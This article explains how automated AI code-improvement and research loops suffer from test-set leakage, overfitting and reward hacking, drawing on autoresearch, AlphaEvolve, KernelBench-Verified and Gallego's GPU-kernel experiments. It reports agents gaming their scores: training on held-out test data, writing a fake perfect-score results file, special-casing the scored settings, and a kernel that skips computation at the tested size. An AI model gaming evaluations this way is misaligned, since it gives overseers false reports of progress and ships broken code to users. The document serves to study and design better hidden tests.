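# Test-set leakage and reward hacking in automated code-improvement and research loops

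## What an automated improvement loop is and how leakage enters it

An automated improvement loop, or search loop, is a procedure in which an AI model proposes a change to a program or a machine-learning experiment, software scores the result, and the loop keeps or discards the change based on the score. The cycle repeats, often hundreds of times and with nobody watching. Engineers use such loops to speed up code, train models more cheaply and look for better algorithms. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats speedups from these loops as one piece of evidence on how far AI can accelerate AI research.

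An automated improvement loop keeps whatever raises the score, but the score can rise for reasons that have little to do with a better program. The selected program may do well only on the data or inputs that the loop used for scoring. The model may also have seen the test answers or changed the code that computes the score. In these cases the log shows steady progress, but the improvement is smaller or absent when the program is run elsewhere.

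Two Google DeepMind systems set the pattern for automated improvement loops. FunSearch (2023) had a language model write short programs for open mathematical problems, then gave the best-scoring programs back to the model to build on in its next attempt. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to longer programs and practical targets, including GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors.

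### One turn of the loop

One example is *autoresearch*, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, has to find the best way to train a small language model for five minutes on a single graphics processor. Karpathy (2026) lists three files that matter. The agent edits only train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. The file prepare.py holds the data preparation, some fixed constants and the scoring code, and nobody is supposed to edit it. The human writes the agent's instructions in plain English in program.md.

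In each turn of the loop, the agent looks at the current code and the results of earlier attempts, thinks of a change and edits train.py. The computer trains a model with the edited version, called a candidate, for five minutes, not counting start-up. The evaluator (the code and test cases that check and score a candidate) then computes one number. If that number is better than the score of the incumbent, the best version so far, the agent commits the change and the candidate becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, the agent resets the code. According to the reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent may try a few times to repair a run that crashes, and under Karpathy's instructions it never stops to ask a human for input. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

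The agent also sees each result, good or bad, so its next proposal depends on all the earlier scores, unlike in a test of a hundred ideas written down in advance.

The number itself is "validation bits per byte", and lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The evaluator adds up the losses over a fixed amount of validation text and converts the sum:

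bits per byte = total loss ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural-logarithm units to bits. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the comparison fair between candidates with different vocabularies, because a larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If the loss averages 3.0 per token and a token averages 4.5 bytes, the score is 3.0 ÷ (0.693 × 4.5), or about 0.96 bits per byte. A model with that score could in principle compress raw text, which takes eight bits per byte, to about an eighth of its size.

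VentureBeat reports that in one overnight run, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 (2.8%). Most attempts fail. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces Karpathy's chart of an early run, which kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments, and mentions another run on a bigger setup, which kept 29 from 276. Karpathy then left an agent to tune a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 improved the model and carried over to larger ones.

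The evidence for that last point is fairly good. Autoresearch is a cut-down version of Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a project with a public leaderboard for the time a training run needs to match GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. With the 20 changes in place, that time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, on a model that Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) describes as larger but still fairly small. The agent had selected changes by bits per byte, whereas the leaderboard uses CORE, a composite score over a range of language tasks, to decide when a run has matched GPT-2. The two measures do not always move together. Between the second and third *nanochat* runs on the leaderboard, bits per byte got slightly worse (0.74504 to 0.74645) while CORE got better (0.2578 to 0.2602), though differences that small may be noise. Changes that merely suited the quirks of one validation text would probably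 not have shortened the time to GPT-2. But the 11% is for all 20 changes together, so it doesn't establish that each one helped, and VentureBeat's statement that they "transferred perfectly" claims more than the figure supports.

Other gains probably depend on the five-minute limit. In a session that *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes, the biggest gain came from halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into five minutes. On the nanochat leaderboard, where a run takes two or three hours, one of the earlier records came from increasing the batch to a million tokens. These results don't contradict each other, since the models and hardware differ, but anyone who applied "smaller batches are better" from the overnight log to a long run could well lose time.

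Users saw the danger within days. One of them, alexisthual, asked Karpathy on the project's discussion page whether that many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. According to adlrocha, Karpathy acknowledged the problem there. VentureBeat quotes Karpathy as replying that "these are real and substantial gains", but that reply was to a different user, samionb, who had asked whether a drop from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable, so it doesn't settle the question of spoiling. The nanochat result is a better answer, though a partial one. Some improvements from one session failed to replicate in the next, and adlrocha quotes Karpathy as saying, "These things are fragile." One that failed was a 5% warmup (a gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training), which appears in Tan's chart as a kept improvement.

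Developers quickly applied the same loop to other problems. The programmer Simon Willison describes one who had Claude run 90 experiments to make a large model run efficiently from a computer's solid-state drive. According to Kahn, Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Interpreting such a percentage requires knowing which data produced it.

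### Training, validation and test data

By long-standing convention, machine learning researchers divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's weights, and the validation data to choose between models or between settings such as the learning rate. They set the test data aside until the choice is final, then use it to estimate how well the chosen model will perform on new data.

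The third part is necessary because choosing is a kind of fitting. In the course slides *Proper evaluation protocols*, Fleuret warns of a "meta" over-fitting through experiments, in which someone who tunes settings by trying them out adapts those settings to the validation data, much as training adapts the weights to the training data. A search loop can do this a hundred times in a night, much faster than a person.

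Autoresearch has training and validation data but no test set. It trains the model's weights on the training text and scores the model on the validation text, which supplies the single metric in its description, "one GPU, one file, one metric". This is the visible score, which the search uses to select changes. A hidden score comes from data or settings that played no part in the search, and a gain transfers if it also holds on the hidden score. The closest thing to a hidden score for autoresearch is the time to GPT-2. Code optimisation has the same division under other names. For example, if a loop times a GPU kernel on three matrix sizes, those sizes are its validation data.

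*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with a built-in hidden score. An agent wrote benchmarks and revised the questions over ten rounds to make them harder, using feedback from two models that attempted them. Because an agent could succeed at this by finding questions that happened to be hard for those two models, a third model also took every version of the test, and the agent never saw its results. On one benchmark, for which a human had given detailed directions, the two models in the loop ended at 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100 and the third at 39.1, so the difficulty had transferred to a model outside the loop.

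A test set that somebody consults after every experiment has become a validation set, even if it is still called a test set. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor, a Simple New Estimate for Adaptive Data Analysis*, even careful researchers can let test data influence their models. Researchers who would never train on test data still borrow design choices from published papers, which presumably report only the best of many models tried on the same test set. A language model exposed to those papers starts with the same borrowed choices.

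### Three routes of leakage

Leakage means that information about the evaluation behind a claim reaches the search. It can do so in three ways.

Leakage can enter through the data. In one run that Li and colleagues list, the agent added the held-out test set to its training data and repeated it up to ten times. Leakage can also be accidental. In one of their benchmark-writing runs, evidence files that should have been neutral contained notes that gave away the answers, and the models taking the test scored at the ceiling. The fault could not be detected from the scores, because a benchmark that is too easy gives the same result. The fault emerged when the model that had written the benchmark reviewed the questions in a separate role as judge.

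Leakage can come through access to the test cases or the scoring code. One agent used the fact that the classes in a test set were equally frequent to force its predictions into the same proportions. Li and colleagues point out that moving the test data to another machine does not fully prevent this kind of leakage, because an agent can often read or infer how the evaluator works. The reading notes *karpathy/autoresearch* point out that nothing technical prevents the agent in autoresearch from removing the time limit or altering the scoring function, but conclude that the written instructions were enough "at least for this setup and using claude". That conclusion comes from one model on one task, so it is not a safe basis for using a different model or for work with more at stake.

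Leakage can also enter when a loop repeatedly scores changes on the same validation data. In the Hacker News thread that simonpure opened about autoresearch, a user noticed that the last kept improvement on Karpathy's chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only fixes which random numbers the training run uses. The new seed happened to give a lower, and therefore better, score on that validation text, so the change was kept. In a later session, the same seed brought no benefit.

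The third route is the hardest to see because no file ends up where it shouldn't. An agent that cannot open the validation text can still learn a little about it from each score. How much it can learn depends on the number of scores and the size of the dataset, a relationship with its own mathematical literature. The effect in practice has often been smaller than the theory's worst case, and on several heavily reused benchmarks most of the reported gains have held up on fresh data.

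### Overfitting, leakage and reward hacking

People often use "overfitting", "leakage" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, which causes practical problems because the remedies differ. A gain is overfitted when it depends on peculiarities of the visible evaluation and so does not transfer. Leakage means that information went where it should not have. Reward hacking means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

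Any of them can occur without the others. Suppose a loop tunes a kernel to three matrix sizes, and the engineer then times the winner on ten sizes that the search never used. If the winner is slow on those ten, it has overfitted, but nothing has leaked, and the engineer will report the slow timings. Leakage would begin if the engineer sent the ten timings back to the agent for another round and then quoted them as the result. A search can also draw hundreds of scores from one validation set and still end with a gain that transfers, as about 20 changes from Karpathy's two-day run did. In another case from Li and colleagues, an agent writes a fake results file containing a perfect score, which requires no knowledge of the test data.

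The boundary of reward hacking is disputed. Li and colleagues require that the agent obtain its reward "by subverting the measurement rather than by accomplishing the task". This includes fabricating results, editing the grader and training on test data, but not genuine iteration. Under this definition, a reader can never tell from the final score whether the agent hacked its reward, and has to read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's commands, edits and scores during a run.

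Others define reward hacking by its outcome. In a formal treatment of reinforcement learning, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward hackable if some change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. Their definition requires neither tampering nor intent. Extending it to search loops leads to the view that any visible gain without a real gain is reward hacking, including ordinary overfitting.

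The narrow definition is hard to apply. One category in Li and colleagues' table of hacks is itself called overfitting, and covers agents that exploit known properties of the test distribution. They also describe how METR's researchers set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target loss in the shortest time. Some agents froze part of the model's weights, or stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. It was unclear whether these were hacks or clever readings of the rules, and the researchers needed the contest's human maintainer to separate the brittle gains from legitimate optimisation.

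The change of seed is just as awkward. Fleuret lists ways to cheat in machine learning, ordered from bad to "are you kidding?", with seed selection last, after over-tuning and choosing a convenient dataset. Li and colleagues also count picking lucky seeds among the hacks they saw. But autoresearch allows the agent to change anything in train.py, including the seed, so the agent broke no rule. Arguing over the label in such a case seems to me of little use, because the rules of the task decide it.

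Someone deciding whether to use the winning candidate first needs to know whether its gain is real, and a well-designed hidden test will expose both a lucky seed and an overfitted kernel. The cause of a false gain matters afterwards, because it affects how much of the run can be trusted. An overfitted change invalidates only its own gain, and the rest of the run may be sound. If the agent has edited the grader even once, every later score from that run is suspect, including the hidden score if the same code computes it.

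### Why selection is enough

The keep-or-discard rule alone can lead a loop to a worthless winner, even if every proposal was made in good faith. Sometimes the model has also engaged in misconduct.

Fleuret trained the same network 100 times on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random starting weights. The worst run had an error rate of 1.3%, the median 1.0% and the best 0.82%. A loop that tried these runs one after another and kept the best would record a drop in error of almost a fifth from a typical starting point, although all 100 programs were the same. Because the loop keeps lucky results and discards unlucky ones, the incumbent's score tends to overstate how good it is, and a longer search has more chances to produce a lucky result.

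The same thing happens when the differences between candidates are real but matter only where the loop measures them. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit worked, but it relied on physical peculiarities of that chip and did not work properly on others of the same type. The algorithm only made random changes and kept the configurations that did best, so no intent to cheat was involved.

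Some critics of autoresearch said that Karpathy had only rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings, mostly by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. Karpathy replied, in a quote reported by Kahn, that his agent is an actual language model "writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments, with access to the internet". This freedom increases the risk of leakage. A conventional search over learning rates can overfit only by landing on a lucky learning rate, while an agent that can write any code has many more ways to fit the peculiarities of an evaluation, by accident or otherwise. Even when the agent is well behaved, the rule it works under still rewards accidental fits.

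## Deciding what a speedup must hold for and choosing hidden tests

An accidental fit to the evaluation does harm only if someone later uses the winning program on something the evaluation left out, so the owner of a search loop has to decide before the first round what the result is for. The gain needs to transfer only if the result is a method that people will run on new inputs. When the goal is a single object, such as one arrangement of circles, the visible test is the whole task.

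### One object or a method

A popular test problem for search loops is to pack 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.63586, and that a later system, ShinkaEvolve, reached 2.63598. The result is a list of 26 centres and 26 radii, so the gain only has to hold on the visible test. It doesn't matter whether the program that found the list would do well with 27 circles, and a program that only printed the list would be just as good.

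The check itself can still be too lenient. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows 0.0000001, and OpenEvolve's allows 0.000001. OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind. Its rule lets every circle grow by half the tolerance, which adds about 0.00001 to the total, or roughly a tenth of the gap between AlphaEvolve's record and ShinkaEvolve's. *ThetaEvolve* shrinks the circles slightly so that the packing also passes with zero tolerance. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a one-script loop that broke ten records on Packomania, a public table of the best known packings, at a cost of $28. That loop also has a verifier separate from the packing program.

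Weak checks are a danger in this kind of work. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and sometimes saw it exploit a leaky verifier. For example, a verifier could be exploited if it checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when the condition had to hold everywhere.

They used the system in two ways, which match the two goals. In "search mode", each candidate is a program that searches for one good object within a time limit, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. Each new program starts from the best object so far, so a late winner may be good only at improving an almost finished solution. That is acceptable to the mathematicians, who keep the object and can discard the program. In this mode AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64-by-64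 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but had failed to find it in months of trying. In "generalizer mode", each candidate has to solve the problem for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes.

An AlphaEvolve experiment shows how easily a program can succeed on the scored inputs without working on others. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad requires covering an n-by-n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 36, this is 45 tiles, compared with 70 for the easy construction. The prompt told AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every n, but the evaluator scored it only on perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal on perfect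 squares and erratic on other sizes.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on the goal. The Olympiad problem concerns n = 2025, which is 45 squared, so the program did what was needed for the competition. It is unreliable as a general tiling method, and the sentence in the prompt about every n did not prevent that.

In mathematics, a proof can sometimes make hidden tests unnecessary. Georgiev and colleagues also looked for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and scored each construction on many large primes. For one three-dimensional construction, two other AI systems then proved a formula for its size and checked the proof by computer. The proof covers every prime the formula applies to, including those nobody tried. Engineers have no such proof of a GPU kernel's speed, so they must measure it.

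### What may stay fixed

Most engineering falls between a single object and a fully general method. For example, a company may run one kernel millions of times on matrices of one size, with different numbers each time. The size is then part of the task, and only the numbers change.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws the line at this point. It re-examines KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a model writes a GPU kernel to replace code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its hidden tests keep the array sizes fixed, because a programmer who knows the size can write faster code, and the paper counts using that knowledge as ordinary good practice. For example, one kernel by GPT-5.5 loops over exactly 64 channels, so the compiler can lay out the entire loop in advance, and it ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

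KernelBench's standard test fills the arrays with random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 exploited this in a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the array had the size used in the test, the kernel returned its input unchanged, for a measured speedup of 374×. At any other size, it computed ReLU properly.

To expose such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and reject a kernel that gives a wrong answer on any of the versions. The negated inputs expose the ReLU kernel. A correctness test at a new size would have missed it, because the kernel runs the correct code there. A hidden test therefore has to change the property that a shortcut relies on (here the positive inputs) and keep the condition that triggers it (here the array size). Nobody knows the shortcut in advance, so several hidden tests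 are needed, each changing something different.

A library that strangers will call with arrays of any size should not assume a fixed size. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that kernels with off-by-one errors, or with assumptions about how the data divides into blocks, can pass at the tested size and fail at others. Given 100 channels, a loop over exactly 64 would silently ignore 36 of them. Even where supporting one size is acceptable, a one-line check that rejects all other sizes is easy to add and prevents a wrong answer later.

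So whether a few lines of code are good engineering or a defect can depend on the claim. The owner of the loop has to write down the claim, stating what will vary when people use the result. Besides sizes and values, this may include the number format, the hardware and, for a training recipe such as autoresearch's, the length of the run. The number format alone can reverse a result. On one KernelBench problem, a GPT-5.5 kernel that merged several steps into one ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed with 32-bit numbers and at 1.70 times with a 16-bit format, because the matrix multiplication that took up most of the running time takes half as long in 16 bits.

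### Gallego's kernel experiments

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often gains persist in new settings when the claim includes those settings, using 22 GPU-kernel tasks. Ten are scientific calculations, such as simulating waves or the motion of stars, from Gallego's earlier collection, *Metal-Sci* (2026). The other twelve are building blocks of modern cryptography. The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs, and all the experiments ran on one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro.

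Each task has a starting kernel, three visible settings and one hidden setting. In most tasks the settings differ in the size of the problem. In others the hidden setting changes the prime number used for the arithmetic, the variant of a hash function or the statistical distribution of the data. A kernel receives its setting as a parameter when it runs. In the cryptographic tasks, the task description requires the kernel to work for whatever values it receives.

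Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on every task, with no instruction to game the test. In each round, the model received the task description, the incumbent kernel and detailed feedback on its last attempt, including the speed at each visible setting. It then wrote a new kernel, which replaced the incumbent only if its visible score was strictly higher. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. After each run, the evaluator tested the final incumbent on the hidden setting, and the model never received the result.

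To compute the visible score, the evaluator first divides the kernel's speed at each setting by the highest speed that the chip could reach on that calculation. This gives a fraction, f, between 0 and 1. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any output is wrong:

visible score = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3) if every output is correct, otherwise 0

The hidden score is simply f at the hidden setting, again with zero for a wrong output. Gallego then reports two ratios:

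in-distribution speedup = visible score of the winner ÷ visible score of the starting kernel

hidden speedup = hidden score of the winner ÷ hidden score of the starting kernel

The chip's maximum speed appears in both the numerator and denominator of each ratio and cancels, so the ratios are ordinary speedups. An in-distribution speedup of 2× means the winner is twice as fast on a typical visible setting.

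Using the geometric mean as the "typical" speedup is a choice, because it gives each setting the same weight however long it takes to run. In a task that simulates a magnetic material on square grids of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells a side, Opus's winner had an in-distribution speedup of 1.13×, but only 0.96× on each of the two larger grids, where it was slower than the starting kernel. Its speedup on the smallest grid must therefore have been about 1.6×. If running time grows in proportion to the number of cells, running all three grids once would take nearly 4% longer with the winner than with the starting kernel, even though the winner has the better visible score.

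Both ratios also depend on the quality of the starting kernel. Zhang and colleagues found that on problems that chain several operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.67× to 0.88× when they switched on a standard hardware feature in the PyTorch version. Gallego's figures measure progress from a given starting kernel, so they don't show that the winners beat expert code.

Of 65 completed runs, 53 ended with an in-distribution speedup of at least 1.05×, which Gallego counts as a win. In 37 of these, the winner was also correct and at least 1.05× faster on the hidden setting. The other 16, or 30% of the wins, failed to transfer.

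Many of the gains that transferred were large and carried over in full. On a calculation with elliptic curves, Opus's winner was 2.70× faster on the visible curve and 2.71× faster on a different hidden one. It read the curve's constants at run time and had no special code for any of them. But the 1.05× threshold is low, and some of the 37 passed it after losing most of their gain. Opus's winner on one task fell from 8.36× to 1.18×, and on another from 44.0× to 4.80×. A 4.80× speedup is still an excellent result, but someone who had planned around 44× would hardly call it a success.

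### Why wins failed to transfer

Gallego examined the code and measurements of all 16 failures and assigned a cause to each. The table gives the number of failures with each cause and one example. The last row instead covers winners that passed the hidden test and that Gallego counts among the 37.

| Cause | Failed wins | Example | In-distribution speedup | Hidden speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tuned only the code that the visible settings run | 9 | Sum over a product of functions, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
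| The code for other settings gives wrong results | 2 | Random sampler, Opus 4.7 | 10.6× | Wrong output |
| The strategy suits the statistics of the visible data or sizes | 3 | Sorting points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The hidden setting leaves no room for improvement | 2 | Wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| The task description gave the hidden setting away | 0 (4 passed) | Keccak hash function, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4× | 15.7× |

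**Tuning only the measured code.** One cryptographic task is to multiply several functions together and add up the results. All three visible settings used two functions. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch with a hand-arranged calculation for two functions, which it described in its notes as "the benchmark case". Any other number of functions went to a slower general routine. On the hidden setting, which used three functions and a different prime, the winner ran at 0.90× the speed of the kernel it had replaced.

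Gallego calls this fingerprinting, meaning that the program behaves differently depending on which test setting it recognises. GPT-5.5 did the same with a three-dimensional Fourier transform, a calculation that splits data into frequencies. It wrote fast routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, the three visible sizes, and used a textbook formula for everything else. On a cube with sides of 256, that formula needs about 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting kernel's method. The new kernel was 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible sizes but only 0.23 times as fast in the hidden test, so it would have slowed down the work of a user with larger cubes.

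A kernel can fit the visible settings in the same way without any branch. In a task that multiplies large binary numbers, Opus rewrote a shared routine to use a small look-up table. Under the visible settings, the compiler places three copies of the routine in each thread, and the kernel sped up 2.10×. The hidden setting needs fifteen copies, and their tables no longer fit in the registers, the fastest memory on the chip. The kernel still gave correct answers there, but it dropped to 0.34× its old speed. Ten rounds of recorded reasoning contain no mention of the hidden setting. The rewrite improved what the feedback measured, and a reviewer would have found no suspicious condition in the new routine.

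**Wrong results on the unmeasured branch.** One statistics task was to draw random samples from a d-dimensional distribution. The visible settings used d = 8, 16 and 32. Opus wrote a version of the kernel for each of these values and sent every other value to the version for 32. At the hidden value of 24, the kernel processed 32 entries when only 24 existed, and the spread of its samples was about ten standard deviations from the target. The numbers still looked plausible, and anyone who trusted the 10.6× speedup would have shipped a broken sampler. Gemini kept a general routine for unlisted values, and its code was 17.6× faster at 24.

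In the other case, the outcome depended on one constant. Gemini wrote correct code for the prime in the visible settings, with an in-distribution speedup of 36.5×. It also wrote code for a second prime, but the search never ran that code, and the constant in it was wrong by 5 in about nine billion. GPT-5.5 got the constant right, and its speedup fell from 46.0× to 27.2×.

A speedup can also depend on the statistics of the visible data. One task sorts points on a curve into buckets and adds up the points in each bucket. The visible points were spread evenly, so Gemini assigned each bucket to a single lane of the processor, which handled that bucket's points one after another. In the hidden data, about 38% of the points fell into one bucket. The other lanes waited while one lane worked through it, and the speedup fell from 6.87× to 1.02×. Gemini's code had no branch to recognise the hidden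 data, and no branch could have done so without a lot of extra computation.

**No room for improvement.** Opus made a wave simulation 1.26× faster, mostly on the smallest grid. On the hidden grid, the starting kernel and the winner both moved data at about 97% of the rate that the memory allows. The gain was real, but there was almost no room for one at the hidden grid's size. The other harmless failure, a Gemini kernel whose speedup fell from 1.40× to 1.01×, has the same explanation.

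"Gaming" seems too strong a word for some of these cases, since Zhang and colleagues call it good practice to write special code for a common case. It is a failure here because the kernel was supposed to work in other settings too.

### When the description gives the hidden setting away

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions mistakenly named the hidden setting. The description for Keccak, a hash function, specified the variant used in the hidden test, and Gemini's winner contained a branch for that variant's parameters. Four winners passed the hidden test in this way. Their speedups on the hidden test are weak evidence of how they would perform on a setting that the description hadn't mentioned.

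Gallego then ran a controlled test in which all three models repeated the three tasks, once with the original description and once with the hidden setting removed from everything the model could see. Four of the nine winners contained special code for the hidden setting when it was disclosed, and none of those four model-task pairs produced such code when it was removed. GPT-5.5 did write one branch for a hidden setting without any disclosure. On a task with chains of hashes, it wrote code for several output widths, including the hidden width of 32 bytes, which is standard in a published signature scheme. It tuned the code for every width, and the result was 20.8× faster on the hidden one.

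The experiment is good evidence that the disclosure caused the special code, because a modulus such as 8,380,417 does not get into a program by accident. It is much weaker evidence about how the disclosure affected hidden scores. Seven of nine winners passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego stresses GPT-5.5's result on a transform used in the Kyber encryption standard, where the hidden speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68× when the second modulus was removed from the description. But the other two models improved on the same task after that change, Opus from a wrong output to 2.29× and Gemini from 0.54× to 2.17×. With only one run in each condition, nobody can separate the effect of the disclosure from chance.

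### Combining a visible and a hidden speedup

A winner with 8.14× on one kind of input and 0.90× on another may still be worth using. That depends on how much of the original running time each kind takes up. If w₁ and w₂ are those shares, and s₁ and s₂ the speedups, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂)

Suppose each kind takes half the original time. The first half shrinks to 0.5 ÷ 8.14 = 0.061 and the second grows to 0.5 ÷ 0.90 = 0.556. Together they take 0.617 of the original time, for an overall speedup of about 1.6×. Averaging the two speedups would give 4.5×, which is far too high because the half that slowed down now takes up nine-tenths of the new running time.

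By the same formula, this winner saves time overall as long as the hidden kind of input makes up less than about 89% of the original running time. The limit is about 21% for the binary multiplication (2.10× and 0.34×) and about 16% for the Fourier transform (2.95× and 0.23×). These limits are illustrations, since Gallego did not measure how often real users need each setting. Anyone running a loop for their own company can measure this.

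It is often better to use the winner only for the settings where it is faster, and keep the old kernel for the rest, than to accept or reject it outright. In the half-and-half example, that gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.061 + 0.5), or about 1.8×. This works only for settings the hidden test covered, because the engineer has to know where the winner is slow. The formula doesn't apply to wrong outputs, because speed elsewhere cannot make up for them.

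### How much weight the 30% can bear

These results come from one chip, with one run of each model on each task. A simple confidence interval for 16 failures in 53 wins runs from about 20% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks, so their results are not independent. Opus and GPT-5.5 had six failures each and Gemini had four, and these counts are far too small to rank the models.

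Results vary a lot between single runs. Gallego repeated three of the Opus runs. The new hash-chain winner performed almost the same as the first, at 17.6× on both the visible and hidden settings. On the task with the product of functions, the new winner had no branch for two functions, yet its hidden speedup was 0.89×, just as before. On binary multiplication, none of the ten new candidates beat the starting kernel, so the study's most striking failure, a 2.10× visible speedup that fell to 0.34× on the hidden setting, did not recur. The Kyber runs with the original description also happened to repeat part of the main study. Opus's winner in the main study was correct and 2.21× faster on the hidden setting, but its winner in the repeat gave wrong output.

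Assigning causes also takes some judgement. An AI system graded the cases under written rules, and a second AI grader, which didn't see the first grades, agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases. They agreed on 18 when the only distinction was between harmless cases and the rest. They disagreed, for example, about the kernel with the look-up table, which the second grader attributed to a strategy fitted to the visible data.

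A search of ten to fifteen rounds is short compared with the hundred experiments autoresearch can run in a night. In the scientific tasks, most incumbents stopped changing by about the eighth round, although one Opus run made its best improvement in round 23. These runs cannot show whether a longer search would produce more failures, because special cases accumulate, or fewer, because the model eventually finds a better general method.

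Other chips are the largest gap, at least for speed. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that the speedup of correct AI-written kernels varied up to 21.4-fold across GPUs. On Nvidia's A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on its L20. Correctness seems to carry over better. The automatic checker in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* gave the same verdicts on five classes of GPU for the 26 operations it covered. A team with several kinds of hardware could reasonably check most outputs for correctness on one machine, but it has to time the winning kernel on each kind.

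The individual cases are stronger evidence than the 30% rate, which won't necessarily hold for other loops. They show that capable models produce each of these failures within a dozen or so rounds, even without encouragement to cheat, and that one extra measurement at the end is enough to find many of them.

### Choosing hidden tests

A hidden setting is useful if no one, including the model, could have listed it in advance. GPT-5.5's winning kernels for two of the grid simulations had special code for the visible sizes, which were all powers of two. The hidden grids were 1,536 and 192 cells wide, so they matched none of the special cases and exposed both kernels. The hidden dimension of 24 in the sampling task was a worse choice. GPT-5.5 wrote separate versions for 8, 16, 24 and 32 without any hint, so the hidden test ran code written specifically for 24. The kernel also had a general routine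 for other dimensions, which may well be fine, but the test did not check it.

The safest procedure is to draw the hidden size at random from a wide range after the search has ended. If there are 100,000 equally likely sizes, a program with special code for ten of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being tested on one. Gallego also proves a version of this argument, but only for programs with special code for individual settings, so it gives no protection against a strategy that suits a whole range of sizes or a type of data.

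Some settings come from a short public list. The kind of cryptography that Kyber belongs to has only a few standard moduli, and a model's training data may include them all. The Fourier transform in Gallego's tasks accepts only powers of two, so there are few practical sizes. In such cases it makes more sense to put every setting that matters into the visible test. A winning program with a separate, equally well-tuned routine for each setting is then what the user needs. The hidden test can vary something else, such as the data.

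Hidden data should differ from the visible data in structure as well as scale. Zhang and colleagues found that a kernel written by the model Kimi K2.6 matched each row of a table with the wrong target value but still passed all their hidden tests, with a speedup of 8.3×. The output was an average over about a billion independent random entries and targets, so it was almost the same whichever way the kernel paired them. Hidden tests that multiplied everything by 3 or by −1 preserved that independence, so they didn't catch the error. A small table with a clear pattern would have exposed it.

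It also helps to change one property at a time. A test that changes several properties at once is enough to reject a winner, but finding out what to repair takes separate tests. Gallego's hidden setting for the product of functions changed both the number of functions and the prime, so either could have caused a bad result. In the repeated run, where the winner had no branch to explain the slowdown, Gallego tested the two properties separately. The slowdown came from the change of prime, because the model had rewritten multiplication only for the visible one.

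The hidden settings must stay out of everything the model can read, including examples and comments in the task description. Written prohibitions can't replace this. The description of that same task forbade hard-coding configuration values, and Opus's original winner complied by reading the number of functions at run time, but it then branched on that value.

All nine winners with special tuning for the visible settings gave correct outputs on the hidden one, but eight of them were slower there than the starting kernel. A hidden test for correctness alone would have passed them all. The tests of Zhang and colleagues have this weakness because they time kernels only on the original data. One GPT-5.5 kernel computes running products along rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. Within about 150 steps, such a product becomes too small for the computer to represent, so the kernel stops when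 the product reaches zero and fills in zeros for the rest, with a speedup of 4.3×. Zhang and colleagues class this as a hack, but the answers are right for any finite input, because zero times any finite number is zero. The kernel's speed does depend on the test data. Only timing it on numbers close to 1 would show this, because the product would then not reach zero and the kernel would have to work through the whole row.

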